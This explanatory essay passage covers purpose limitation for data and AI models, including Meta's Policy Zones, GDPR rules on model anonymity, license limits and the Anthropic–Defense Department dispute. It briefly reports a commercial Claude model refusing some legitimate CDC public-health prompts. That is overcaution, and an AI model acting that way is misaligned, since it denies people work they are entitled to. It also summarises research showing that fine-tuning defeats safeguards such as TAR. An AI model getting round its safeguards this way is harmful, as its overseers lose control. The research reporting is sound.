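Meta (2025) describes how this works for a label called MESSAGING_DATA, which covers facts such as when a message was delivered but not what it said. When a query reads labeled data, one service works out which tables the query uses and where the results will go. It checks the purpose against the labels and issues a signed token, which a second service verifies before giving access to the data. When labeled data is used for AI training, the software applies the label to the training job and then to the resulting model, so a spam filter trained on message delivery records keeps the label.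 Engineers can override the inferred label.

The company says that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyzes tens of millions of data flows a day. The company also reports trillions of checks an hour on whether users have consented to a use. These figures don't measure how many improper uses the software prevents or misses.

Meta also acknowledges that its software has more trouble following custom programs than queries in SQL, the standard database language, because SQL queries state what they read and write. For some custom programs, Meta still keeps the data apart. Introducing one complex restriction can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. Early versions of the system allowed elaborate rules, but engineers struggled to see why the software had blocked their work. Meta replaced the rules with simple labels that have no hierarchy, unlike the tree that Byun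 and colleagues used, and relied on reclassification to handle the subtleties.

These controls depend on correct labels. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called "age," which may hold a person's age or the time a computer should keep a temporary file. Only the first is personal data. In Meta's system, fixed rules classify about 85% of the items, and a language model handles the new or ambiguous ones. A person must approve any new rule that could change how the system protects sensitive data.

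A mistake at this stage affects every later check. If software labels a column of diagnoses as system data, Policy Zones will allow it wherever system data is allowed. Overall accuracy can hide such mistakes. If 200 of the insurer's 10,000 columns contain health data, a classifier that labels every column harmless is 98% accurate but misses all 200. Meta therefore also measures performance on each category separately.

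### The 2021 document

In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising and business product team told the company's leaders in an internal report that Facebook lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability" over how its systems used data. As a result, the company could not confidently promise that "we will not use X data for Y purpose," according to Engadget's *Leaked document indicates Facebook has little insight*. The engineers added that regulators expected such promises.

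Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published the document after retyping it to protect a source (FlowingData, 2022). Vice's *Facebook Engineers Admit They Don’t Know What They Do With Your Data* quotes the document's best-known passage, which compares user data to a bottle of ink poured into a lake. The engineers asked how anyone could put the ink back in the bottle, or make it flow only to allowed places.

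Two Facebook engineers gave similar evidence in March 2022, in a lawsuit over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A court-appointed expert asked what personal data 55 of the company's systems might hold. The Intercept (2022) reported that Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, said he didn't believe any single person could answer, and that even a large team would have to work at it. He also said that Facebook's engineers rarely drew diagrams of where data went, because the code often served as its own documentation.

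Meta denied that the document showed it was breaking privacy laws. A spokesperson said the document left out the company's extensive controls and reflected the technical solutions Meta was building to expand them. The company also said it was unsurprising that one engineer could not locate every piece of data in such complex systems. That fairly answers the testimony about individuals, but not the engineers' written warning that the company could not confidently promise what purposes its data would be used for.

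Meta conceded in later posts that its older controls did not scale, which partly confirms the warning. It also described a plausible remedy, in which labels such as MESSAGING_DATA help it keep a promise not to use X data for Y purpose. But the posts don't establish how much of the data that worried the advertising engineers now has such labels. To check whether the labels work, an outsider would need to trace some sensitive records through Meta's systems.

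The insurer has a much easier task than Meta. If it keeps its claims in one database and its analysts work in SQL, it could label a few hundred tables by hand and get most of the benefit. It would also need to restrict exports, since the labels wouldn't cover a spreadsheet on a laptop.

### Usage control in European data spaces

Labels normally stop having an effect when data leaves the owner's systems. Usage control tries to keep them in effect at the recipient. In a European data space, organizations exchange data directly under shared technical and legal rules, usually through gateway software called a connector. The supplier attaches a policy to the data in a machine-readable language such as ODRL, a web standard for expressing permissions, prohibitions and duties. For the hospital's addiction study, the insurer might permit research, prohibit passing the data on and require deletion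 after a year.

The two connectors agree on the policy before any data moves. The insurer's connector can reliably block transfers to a recipient that rejects the policy. Enforcing the terms afterwards is harder, because the hospital's researchers will probably open the file in their own statistics software. Unless that software also enforces the policy, the ban on sharing the data further is only a contractual promise in a format that computers can read.

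The European Health Data Space, an EU system for sharing health records, is stricter about secondary use. Under rules that mostly apply from 2029, researchers must work inside a secure environment and may download only non-personal data. The insurer's records would then stay where a public body could control them, but researchers can use only the tools available in that environment.

### Releasing data only to approved code

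A secure enclave lets the supplier approve a particular program instead of trusting the recipient's description of its purpose. Suppose the insurer encrypts its claims and sends them to the fraud unit, but keeps the key:

1. The fraud unit loads a program into the enclave on its processor.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. The insurer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it has reviewed.
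4. If they match, the insurer sends the decryption key to the enclave, which runs the program and releases only its output.

The approved program might list clinics that billed for more than 24 hours of work in a day. If someone changes a line so that the program lists patients instead, its hash changes and the insurer withholds the key. This control is stronger than a purpose label, because declaring a false purpose doesn't let anyone run a different program.

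But the insurer has to understand the code it approves. If it approves a general database tool, the fraud unit can use it to run any query. The insurer must also trust the chip. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract signing keys from Intel's enclaves, which would have let an ordinary computer pass as a secure one. Even with a perfect chip, the enclave can't control what people do with the list of clinics.

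### Data that only one model can read

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Catch-Only-One*, propose encoding data so that it works with one authorized AI model and is useless to others. They call the results "non-transferable examples." The method exploits the fact that a model's first layer ignores, or nearly ignores, some changes to its input. If *W* is the matrix of numbers in that layer and *x* is the input, the owner adds a disturbance *δ* for which *Wδ* is close to zero. Then

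*W*(*x* + *δ*) = *Wx* + *Wδ* ≈ *Wx*.

Suppose a member has 3 prescriptions from 2 doctors, and the authorized model begins by adding the two numbers to get 5. The owner adds 50 to the first number and subtracts 50 from the second, giving 53 and −48, which still add up to 5. Another model, which begins by doubling the first number and adding the second, should get 8 but now gets 58. An image contains thousands of numbers, so there are many such disturbances, and the owner can choose a different one at random for each image.

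Wang and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. When they encoded the images for the model ResNet-50, its accuracy fell only from 80.3% to 80.2%, while four other models scored 0.1% or less, no better than guessing. The results were weaker for SwinV2. Its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 71.7%, and other models scored up to 12.9% on the images encoded for it. In a test of models that answer questions about pictures, the authorized model's score barely changed, while an unauthorized model's score fell from 78.8% to 18.3%.

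The researchers also tried to defeat their own method by retraining five models on encoded images with the correct answers attached, using a simpler collection with ten categories. Accuracy stayed between 10.3% and 11.2%, again about the level of guessing. However, the retraining lasted only three passes through the data, and an attacker who trained for longer might do better. Ordinary file handling can also make authorized models less accurate. Saving encoded images as compressed JPEG files cut one authorized model's accuracy from nearly 99% to 68.4%.

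Whoever encodes the data needs the numbers in the authorized model's first layer, which the model's owner may keep secret. They must also keep the details of the encoding secret. People can't read the encoded data, so an investigator could not check a suspicious bill against it. The main tests used images, not tables of medical claims.

The method's main limitation is that it ties data to a model rather than a purpose. The police could not feed the insurer's encoded records into their own software, but the fraud unit could still run its authorized model on those records and give the police the scores.

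### Declared purposes and real ones

Purpose labels have the same weakness, because the software compares a label with the purpose someone declares and cannot check the person's real intention. Byun and colleagues acknowledged that asking users to state their purpose "requires complete trust on the users." They suggested tying each purpose to a particular application, or inferring it from the employee's job and the time of day. A billing program that can only print reminders is hard to misuse, but a fraud analyst needs a flexible tool, and a police search may look much like a fraud search. Working out someone's purpose from a pattern of searches is a separate task for auditors.

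The organization that runs the system also controls the labels. The insurer's management could add "police" to the claims label, and every blocked search would then run. Meta restricts who can create, attach and remove labels, but its own employees set those restrictions. An administrator may also be able to bypass the check. Agrawal and colleagues imagined Mallory with full control of the computer, reading the database files directly without sending a query. Encrypting the files would help but make them slower and harder to search.

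These are strong objections to relying on purpose labels to stop a determined insider or a government that has changed its mind, but weaker objections to using labels at all, because many improper uses are mistakes. For example, the Medicaid agency, CMS, accidentally sent its file on millions of people to immigration authorities a second time. If CMS had correctly labeled the rows from the states that were suing, software could have blocked that transfer. The same check would probably not have stopped the IRS from releasing addresses, because the statute allowed the declared purpose and the fault lay in how the IRS matched the records.

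Labels also make deliberate misuse harder to excuse. An analyst who wants to search claims for the police has to enter "fraud" as the purpose, and the log records that false statement with the analyst's name and the time. Without labels, the analyst could say that nobody had explained the rule. If managers change the label instead, the log can show who did it and when, provided they can't edit the log too. The insurer could send its regulator a copy of each label change, so that the regulator would see when a restriction was removed.

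## Limiting what a trained model is used for

Purpose labels stop working when a model leaves its maker's systems. In Europe, the law that protected the training data often doesn't limit what the model is used for after that.

### The anonymity gap

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, whose hypothetical hospital trained a depression detector on volunteer patients' speech, also warn that employers could reuse such a model to screen job applicants. Suppose an employer obtains the detector and runs it on recorded interviews. The patients gave their recordings to improve psychiatric care, but four steps seem to free the employer from that purpose:

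1. The GDPR, including purpose limitation, covers only personal data.
2. A model trained on personal data can be anonymous.
3. The GDPR doesn't restrict who may sell, buy or reuse an anonymous model.
4. The patients' purpose therefore doesn't bind the employer.

The GDPR's text supports the first step, but the hospital's training run is still a use of personal data. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, adds that many legal scholars think anonymizing data also needs a justification. If the hospital builds the detector to sell it to employers, it has probably broken the rule before the sale. The gap arises when the hospital trains the model for patients' benefit and somebody finds another use for it, perhaps years later when a larger company buys the firm that holds it.

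The GDPR applies again when the employer scores an applicant, because a guess that a named person is depressed is health data. But Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect applicants' rights to achieve little, because each violation is hard to prove, often looks minor and rarely reaches court. The employer might also feed the detector's result into a larger score for "resilience," so that nobody sees or stores a prediction of depression.

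### When a model counts as anonymous

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models store no personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted that December at the Irish regulator's request, rejects any general rule of that kind. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

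- that someone could extract that person's data from the model itself;
- that someone could obtain it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

The regulator must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including after a leak. A public model may therefore need to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only employees can reach. Some models, such as one tuned to mimic a particular person's voice, fail by design. For other models, the developer should be able to document how it chose and reduced the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how the model performed under attack.

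Everyone in the depression detector's training data was a psychiatric patient. If an attacker can tell that a certain man's voice was in that data, the attacker learns that he had psychiatric treatment, even though the detector outputs only a single score. Membership inference is often too unreliable to prove in court that a developer used someone's data, but the EDPB sets a much lower threshold, since the developer has to show that the risk is insignificant.

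A careful hospital could probably meet that standard by training with enough differential privacy noise. It would then be free under the GDPR to pass the model on, so better protection for the patients would remove the legal limit that might also have protected the job applicants.

Suppose instead that the hospital had no legal ground for training on the recordings. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

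| What happens next | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|
| The hospital uses a model that still contains personal data | The regulator decides case by case. An order to delete that data would also prevent its further use. |
| Another organization uses such a model | The regulator asks whether that organization properly checked where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had found a breach. |
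| Someone uses a model that is truly anonymous | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier breach doesn't make that unlawful. It still covers personal data that people later feed in. |

Anonymization therefore releases a model from its purpose and can also free later users from the consequences of unlawful training. The regulator can still act against the hospital for the original breach, and in a serious case may order it to delete the model. The opinion leaves national regulators to assess whether a model's new purpose is compatible with the old one.

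Later rulings haven't settled how to apply the test. If courts extend the reasoning of *EDPS v SRB* from coded data to models, the detector might be personal data when held by the hospital, because it has the recordings, but anonymous when held by the employer.

In two copyright judgments from November 2025, courts reached different conclusions about whether a model contained its training data. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, because simple prompts could reproduce them. London's High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them. Neither court decided when a model is anonymous under the GDPR.

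### Attaching the purpose to the model

The limits that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose for models would require the hospital to state the model's purpose before training it. The hospital could train, use and transfer the model only for the purposes for which it had collected the recordings, and the same limit would apply to anyone who later got a copy.

A second rule would apply to datasets, because the hospital could otherwise give the employer anonymized recordings to train its own detector. Anyone training a model would have to prove why the data was originally collected, even if it is now anonymous. As evidence that anonymized data could be passed on this way, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite reports that UK Biobank, a large medical research database, shared such data with insurance companies. They also want developers to register models suited to high-risk reuse with a supervisory authority.

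The proposal is unclear about how closely the purposes must match. Its definitions allow only the original purposes, but a later passage allows compatible ones. On the strict reading, a hospital that had promised to use the recordings for diagnosis could not lend the detector to a suicide helpline. On the looser reading, someone would have to apply the five-factor test, whose criteria Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier themselves consider rather insubstantial and arbitrary. The wording of the purpose also matters. Their example, "medical care," clearly excludes hiring, but an employer's occupational health service might claim to provide medical care.

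**Enforcement.** A regulator cannot tell from a model's weights what its maker promised, or see what an employer runs on its own computers. The proposal partly addresses this by requiring the employer to prove where the model came from. An inspector could ask for the documents, and not having them would itself be a breach. But few models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so most users could not comply at first. The rule would probably work for hospitals and large employers, which expect inspections, but much less well for someone running a downloaded model in secret.

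A general-purpose language model learns from text that millions of people wrote for different reasons, so the text has no single original purpose to preserve. Ruschemeier considers it difficult, if not impossible, to ensure compatibility when many outside companies use a model through an interface. The rule might prohibit training on web pages altogether if applied strictly.

A narrower rule could apply only to models built to infer sensitive facts about people, or could list forbidden uses instead of permitted ones. It would still cover the depression detector, but it would not stop an employer from asking a general-purpose model whether an applicant sounds depressed. Another law would have to deal with that use.

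**Lost research.** Researchers often find a good use for a model that its makers never considered. A speech model trained to detect depression might help detect Parkinson's disease, and hospitals would lose time if they had to collect new recordings. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would keep the GDPR's special treatment of research, as long as the resulting models stay in research. They also argue that patients will stop volunteering if their recordings end up helping insurers. This is plausible, but they have no data on how many would refuse. The proposal still creates a problem when a successful research model is ready for ordinary clinics, since treating patients is not research. The hospital could avoid this by naming both research and treatment as purposes when it collects the recordings.

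### What the AI Act already covers

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier wrote before the EU adopted the final AI Act. The Act's high-risk rules, most of which apply from December 2027, include some of what they wanted.

| Proposed rule | High-risk rules in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| State the model's purpose before training | The provider must state an intended purpose for the finished system |
| Match it to the purpose of the data | The provider must record why personal data was first collected, but the Act does not require a match |
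| Bind later users | A company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties, but may still repurpose it |
| Register the model | Providers must register most high-risk systems, but not every model that someone could reuse |

The Act classes software that filters job applicants or sets health insurance prices as high-risk. The employer in the example also faces a stricter rule, a ban since February 2025 on systems that infer emotions from voices or other biometric data at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment and list detecting depression at work as a use the exception doesn't cover. The guidelines are not binding, but they make the detector hard for an employer to defend.

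These rules mainly address the employer's use of the system, not the hospital's decision to share the model. They also miss some harmful uses. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict missed appointments, and a private landlord uses it to reject tenants who seem unreliable. Tenant screening is not generally on the Act's high-risk list, although assessing someone's creditworthiness is. The proposal would cover the landlord because the hospital did not collect its data for choosing tenants.

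### Fine-tuning and attempts to resist it

A new owner can also change what a model does. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on examples of a new task. The fraud unit's model, for instance, has learned to turn raw claims into useful signals, such as how often a member changes doctors, and it combines them into a fraud score. If the police obtained the model and the records of 500 people with a known addiction, they could fine-tune it to predict addiction:

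1. They start with the fraud model's numbers, or weights, and replace its final layer.
2. They run the 500 records, and others from people without an addiction, through the model.
3. They measure the errors and adjust the weights slightly to reduce them.
4. They repeat this until the errors stop falling.

The police need far fewer examples than they would to train from nothing, because the earlier layers already extract most of the relevant signals.

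In 2022 Peter Henderson and colleagues at Stanford proposed "self-destructing models," which are meant to perform badly after such retraining. The developer simulates an attacker during training and looks for weights *θ* that minimize

*L*<sub>wanted</sub>(*θ*) − *λL*<sub>blocked</sub>(*θ′*).

Here *L* is the model's error on a task, *θ′* is the model's weights after the simulated attacker has fine-tuned it, and *λ* sets how much the developer cares about blocking. In a small experiment on short biographies, the method largely prevented a language model from being retrained to identify a person's gender, but the model could still identify the person's profession. The developer has to know which task to block, and a real attacker may use more data than the simulated attacker or a different method.

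Non-transferable learning, introduced in 2021, trains a model to work on one kind of data and fail on others. In 2024, researchers recovered much of the blocked performance using a tenth of the original training data. *Catch-Only-One* applies a similar idea to the data, by encoding it, instead of to the model.

Work on language models has had similar setbacks. A 2024 method called TAR was designed to keep safeguards in place through hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, other researchers found that small changes to the fine-tuning attack, such as a different random seed, could defeat defenses of this type.

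A 2025 project called *Deep Ignorance* had more success with a form of data minimization, filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than earlier defenses had withstood. The models could still use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

None of these methods would protect the job applicants. The employer wants to use the detector to recognize depression in a voice, which is what the hospital built it to do. The methods can block a task or a type of data, but they cannot distinguish a doctor's purpose from an employer's when both submit the same kind of recording.

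The hospital would do better to keep the model on its own server and answer requests only from clinics it has checked. It could then cut off a clinic that misused the scores. A dishonest clinic could still pass scores to an employer, or collect enough of them to train an imitation of the model.

### Licenses and suppliers' terms

A developer that releases a model can use the license to restrict how people use it. The license for BLOOM, a language model that an international research project released in 2022, forbids using the model to predict from text whether someone will commit fraud or another crime. It also requires people who share modified versions to pass on the restrictions.

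People often drop restrictions on a model's use, as most developers who built on StarCoder did. Enforcement is also legally uncertain because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the developer may have only a contract, which normally doesn't bind someone who obtains a copy without agreeing to it. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Meta's downloadable Llama model, whose terms prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorized but could not disable the researchers' copy.

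A supplier that runs the service itself has more power to enforce limits on its use. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review. On September 25 it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

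Microsoft had said in May that an earlier review found no evidence that the Israeli defense ministry had broken its terms. It learned enough to act only after journalists published details. Because it did not read the customer's files, it relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the unit used. *The Guardian* reported that the unit moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the August story. The surveillance therefore probably continued after the cutoff, although Microsoft was no longer involved in that use.

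### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

The AI company Anthropic has had less power over the US Defense Department. Its terms allowed the department to use its Claude models to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control.

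According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its models. The version of Claude for national security customers recorded risk scores for their prompts, but Anthropic could not see the scores. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have had to learn about it from someone else.

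In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. As a purpose statement, "all lawful uses" fails the working test because it rules out only what the law already forbids.

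On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or try to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

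The department used two laws to make the designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. They reached opposite results:

- In San Francisco on August 27, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The government had dropped its earlier argument that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier.
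- In Washington on September 25, an appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority found the designation reasonable because overly constrained models might shut down during important operations. It rejected the claim of retaliation.

A contract clause cannot shut down a model, but the majority's worry has some basis because developers also train models to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

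On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, according to Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court is likely to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Until the court changes the result, the designation that the Washington panel upheld excludes Anthropic from military contracts.

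AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, argues that no supplier should hold "a private veto over lawful operations." The argument has some merit, since voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, who could change the restrictions as freely as they wrote them. But refusing to sell for two purposes doesn't prevent a government from buying elsewhere, and Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

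The Washington ruling makes similar restrictions riskier for every military supplier. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic, warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk. A small company that sells mainly to the government may now accept "all lawful uses" without objecting. Congress can prohibit a use by statute, which would bind the department whichever company supplied the model.

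## Auditing how data is searched

An auditor can see from a search log what the analyst did and what purpose they declared, but still has to judge whether that purpose was the real one.

### What a log can prove

In 2012 the computer scientists Michael Tschantz, Anupam Datta and Jeannette Wing published a formal account of how to infer a purpose from behavior. An earlier version, *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011), notes that existing methods left people to label actions with purposes by intuition alone. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) describes a similar weakness in software that usually treats a purpose as a name with no meaning attached.

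In the 2012 account, an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan for achieving that purpose. The auditor models the analyst's work as a series of choices and scores each outcome by how well it serves the purpose. The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*).

Here *r* is the immediate score, *P* is the probability that the action leads to situation *s′*, and *V*(*s′*) is the value of acting as well as possible from there. The number *γ*, which is below 1, gives later results less weight. An action fits the purpose if no other action available at that point has a higher value. The account also excludes redundant actions, so an analyst can't justify opening a file just because doing so didn't harm the investigation.

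Suppose the insurer's fraud analyst is investigating a clinic that billed for forty hours of work in a day. A plan for finding false bills would include opening the claims of patients the clinic billed that day, but not the prescriptions of a neighbor who never went there. If the neighbor was a patient at the clinic, however, the log looks the same whether the analyst was checking a bill or looking out of curiosity.

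| Rule | The search fits no plan for the named purpose | The search fits such a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Use claims only to detect fraud | The analyst broke the rule | The auditor can't tell |
| Do not use claims for police work | The analyst kept the rule | The auditor can't tell |

An auditor can prove that someone broke a rule limiting data to stated purposes, but cannot prove from the log that anyone followed it. Even the proof of a breach depends on the auditor's model. An analyst who looked up a neighbor's record may have had a tip that the neighbor was lending out an insurance card, or may have typed the wrong number. Requiring a written reason before each search helps, because the auditor can then check whether there was a tip.

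### How many searches to check

Auditors often can't read every entry. If a share *p* of searches is improper, a random sample of *n* searches includes at least one improper search with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1% of searches are improper, an auditor who samples 300 has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1% are improper, the chance drops to about 26%, and the auditor would need to sample nearly 3,000 searches for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every improper search. If the auditor misses half of them because they fit a plausible plan, the chance of catching one in a sample of 300 at the 1% rate falls from 95% to 78%.

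Random sampling is also a poor way to find one person's misconduct. If an analyst looks up an ex-wife once among 100,000 searches, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including that search. The auditor would do better to add a check of searches for people who share an analyst's surname or address.

An auditor who samples the search log cannot find searches missing from it. Suppose analysts run 10,000 logged searches, of which 100 are improper, and another 2,000 through a tool that keeps no log, of which 1,000 are improper. The auditor will estimate that about 1% of searches are improper, however large the sample, but the true figure is 9.2% (1,100 out of 12,000).

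### The rules for searching Section 702 data

The best-measured real case is the FBI's use of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which let the American government target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one. When a target wrote to an American, the government collected the American's side of the exchange too. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose orders are classified when issued, reviewed the program every year.

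Section 702 data has its own minimization procedures, which are narrower than data minimization because they mainly protect US persons. In general, an agency may not reveal a US person's identity in a report unless the person consents, readers need the name to understand the intelligence, or the information is evidence of a crime. Authorized staff at four agencies can search "unminimized" messages, to which nobody has yet applied the procedures.

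Separate rules therefore cover searching. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) sets out three conditions for a proper search:

- The person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence.
- Specific facts must make the search reasonably likely to find some.
- The search must avoid retrieving other information unnecessarily.

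An auditor can check the facts and the search terms against the record. The person's aim is harder to check, for the reason given in the formal account.

### From 278,000 improper searches to 98.66% compliance

In 2023 the government disclosed that FBI staff had run more than 278,000 searches that broke the standard. The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* dates the worst period to late 2020 and early 2021. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, gives examples from those years: searches for people arrested during the 2020 protests, for members of Congress, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

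Many other breaches were accidents caused by software design. FBI systems searched Section 702 data along with other databases unless the user opted out, so some staff didn't know they were searching it. In the summer of 2021, the FBI changed the setting to require users to opt in. Its searches for Americans fell from about 3.17 million in the first half of that year to 223,041 in the second, but almost all the searches in the first half came from a few large batches that one user ran to find potential victims of a Russian hacking threat.

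In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which wrote many of the FBI's own reforms into law and added new ones. A supervisor or an FBI lawyer must now approve a search for an American beforehand, except in emergencies, and the person searching must first write down the facts that justify it. The FBI may no longer run searches solely to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. The Justice Department must now audit, within 180 days, every search that the FBI identifies as being for an American, rather than only a sample.

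| Year (December to November) | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The total number of FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 fell by 87% between 2023 and 2025, despite the rise in the last year reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). The total counts each search term once, so an agent who searches for the same name fifty times adds one to it.

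Justice Department auditors found that 98.66% of the FBI's searches for Americans in the year after the reforms complied with all the rules, and that 99.3% met the search standard itself. Most of the failures were administrative mistakes such as typing errors, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. The FBI's way of counting can also make its record look worse than it is, because if two phone numbers in a batch of fifty fail the standard, all fifty count as improper.

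The inspector general relied on the department's auditors rather than checking individual searches. Lawfare points out that the surveillance court also used the department's figures when it noted an improvement in March 2025. The agreement between the inspector general and the court is therefore weaker evidence than two separate checks would have been. The inspector general also warned that one year was too short to show that the improvement would last.

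### Searches that nobody counted

Since 2014, one of the FBI's main systems for FISA data had included a "participants filter." After running a search, a user could open a drop-down menu of people who had been in contact with the surveillance targets, choose one, and see only that person's messages. The FBI did not treat this as a new search. The software did not require approval or a reason, and it kept no record of the choice.

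Justice Department auditors noticed the filter during a visit to a field office in August 2024. In February 2025 the department decided that each use was a separate search and told the FBI to switch it off. The FBI later restored the filter in a form that records each use and prompts for the usual approvals. Nobody can establish how often staff had used the old version.

Suppose an agent searches for a foreign arms dealer's account and gets 4,000 messages involving 300 people, including an American woman who exchanged 12 messages with him. The agent was already allowed to read those 12 messages, but the filter could bring them up at once instead of leaving the agent to find them among the rest. Typing her name into the search box would have required approval under the 2024 law, but choosing it from the menu did not.

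**The 2026 ruling.** On March 17, 2026, the surveillance court approved another year of collection but objected to similar tools. Its opinion is classified, so the public knows of it only through officials and the press. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that the court found problems with how agencies used filters to narrow results without specifically searching for a target. The American Prospect (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the agencies must re-engineer the tools to follow the rules on searching for Americans.

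In an April speech published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought limits on Section 702, cited press reports that the government was appealing. The outcome does not appear to be public. (Wyden has also warned of a secret legal interpretation of Section 702, but Mother Jones reports that this concerns a different opinion.)

### What the missing searches do to the figures

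The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that wants agents to be required to get a warrant, argues that the filter casts doubt on both the reported fall in searches and the compliance rate. Staff could use the filter for about ten of the twelve months covered by the 98.66% compliance rate. The institute cites press reports that the FBI kept using another filter and that the NSA and CIA had similar ones. If those reports are correct, the 2025 totals are also incomplete.

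The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is much less worried about the old filter. It thinks the privacy risk was minimal because, except in rare cases, the filter showed only messages the first search had already returned. Justice Department officials thought most uses would probably have met the search standard, and their investigation found no sign that anyone had used the filter improperly. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, welcomes this explanation for demystifying the debate. But the software had kept no records, so investigators were unlikely to find much evidence of any misuse.

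The two sides partly measure different things. Suppose the FBI recorded 6,000 searches for Americans in the year, and staff also chose Americans from the filter 2,000 times. Suppose also that all 2,000 choices lacked approval and a written reason, but 95% would have met the search standard.

| Measure | Recorded searches only | With the filter included |
|---|---|---|
| Followed every rule | 98.7% | 74.0% |
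| Met the search standard | 99.3% | 98.2% |

If these invented numbers were accurate, the board would be right that few staff looked for something they shouldn't have, but the published compliance rate would still be badly wrong, as the Brennan Center says. The 2,000 is a guess and could be far too high or too low. The fall from 57,094 searches to 5,518 is also uncertain, but the filter was already available throughout 2023, so it explains the fall only if staff used it more in 2024.

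The board is concerned that staff now avoid legitimate searches. The Justice Department suggested three reasons: the paperwork, fatigue with constant audits, and fear of discipline for simple mistakes. Nobody has studied the question systematically, and the evidence is mostly what staff told investigators. If staff are right, the FBI could miss a link between a foreign plot and someone in the United States.

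The Justice Department says some staff may be reading through Section 702 messages by hand instead of searching them. The board worries that this is inefficient. It could also be worse for privacy, because someone looking for one American's messages by hand may read those of many others. Reading by hand doesn't count as a search, so it would lower the official number of searches.

The board's document is a staff report, and the board had too few members to approve it with a formal vote. It appeared on April 2, 2026, but it covers the rules as the court approved them in 2025, so it does not settle whether the tools in the March 2026 ruling were equally harmless.

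### Whether the law is still in force

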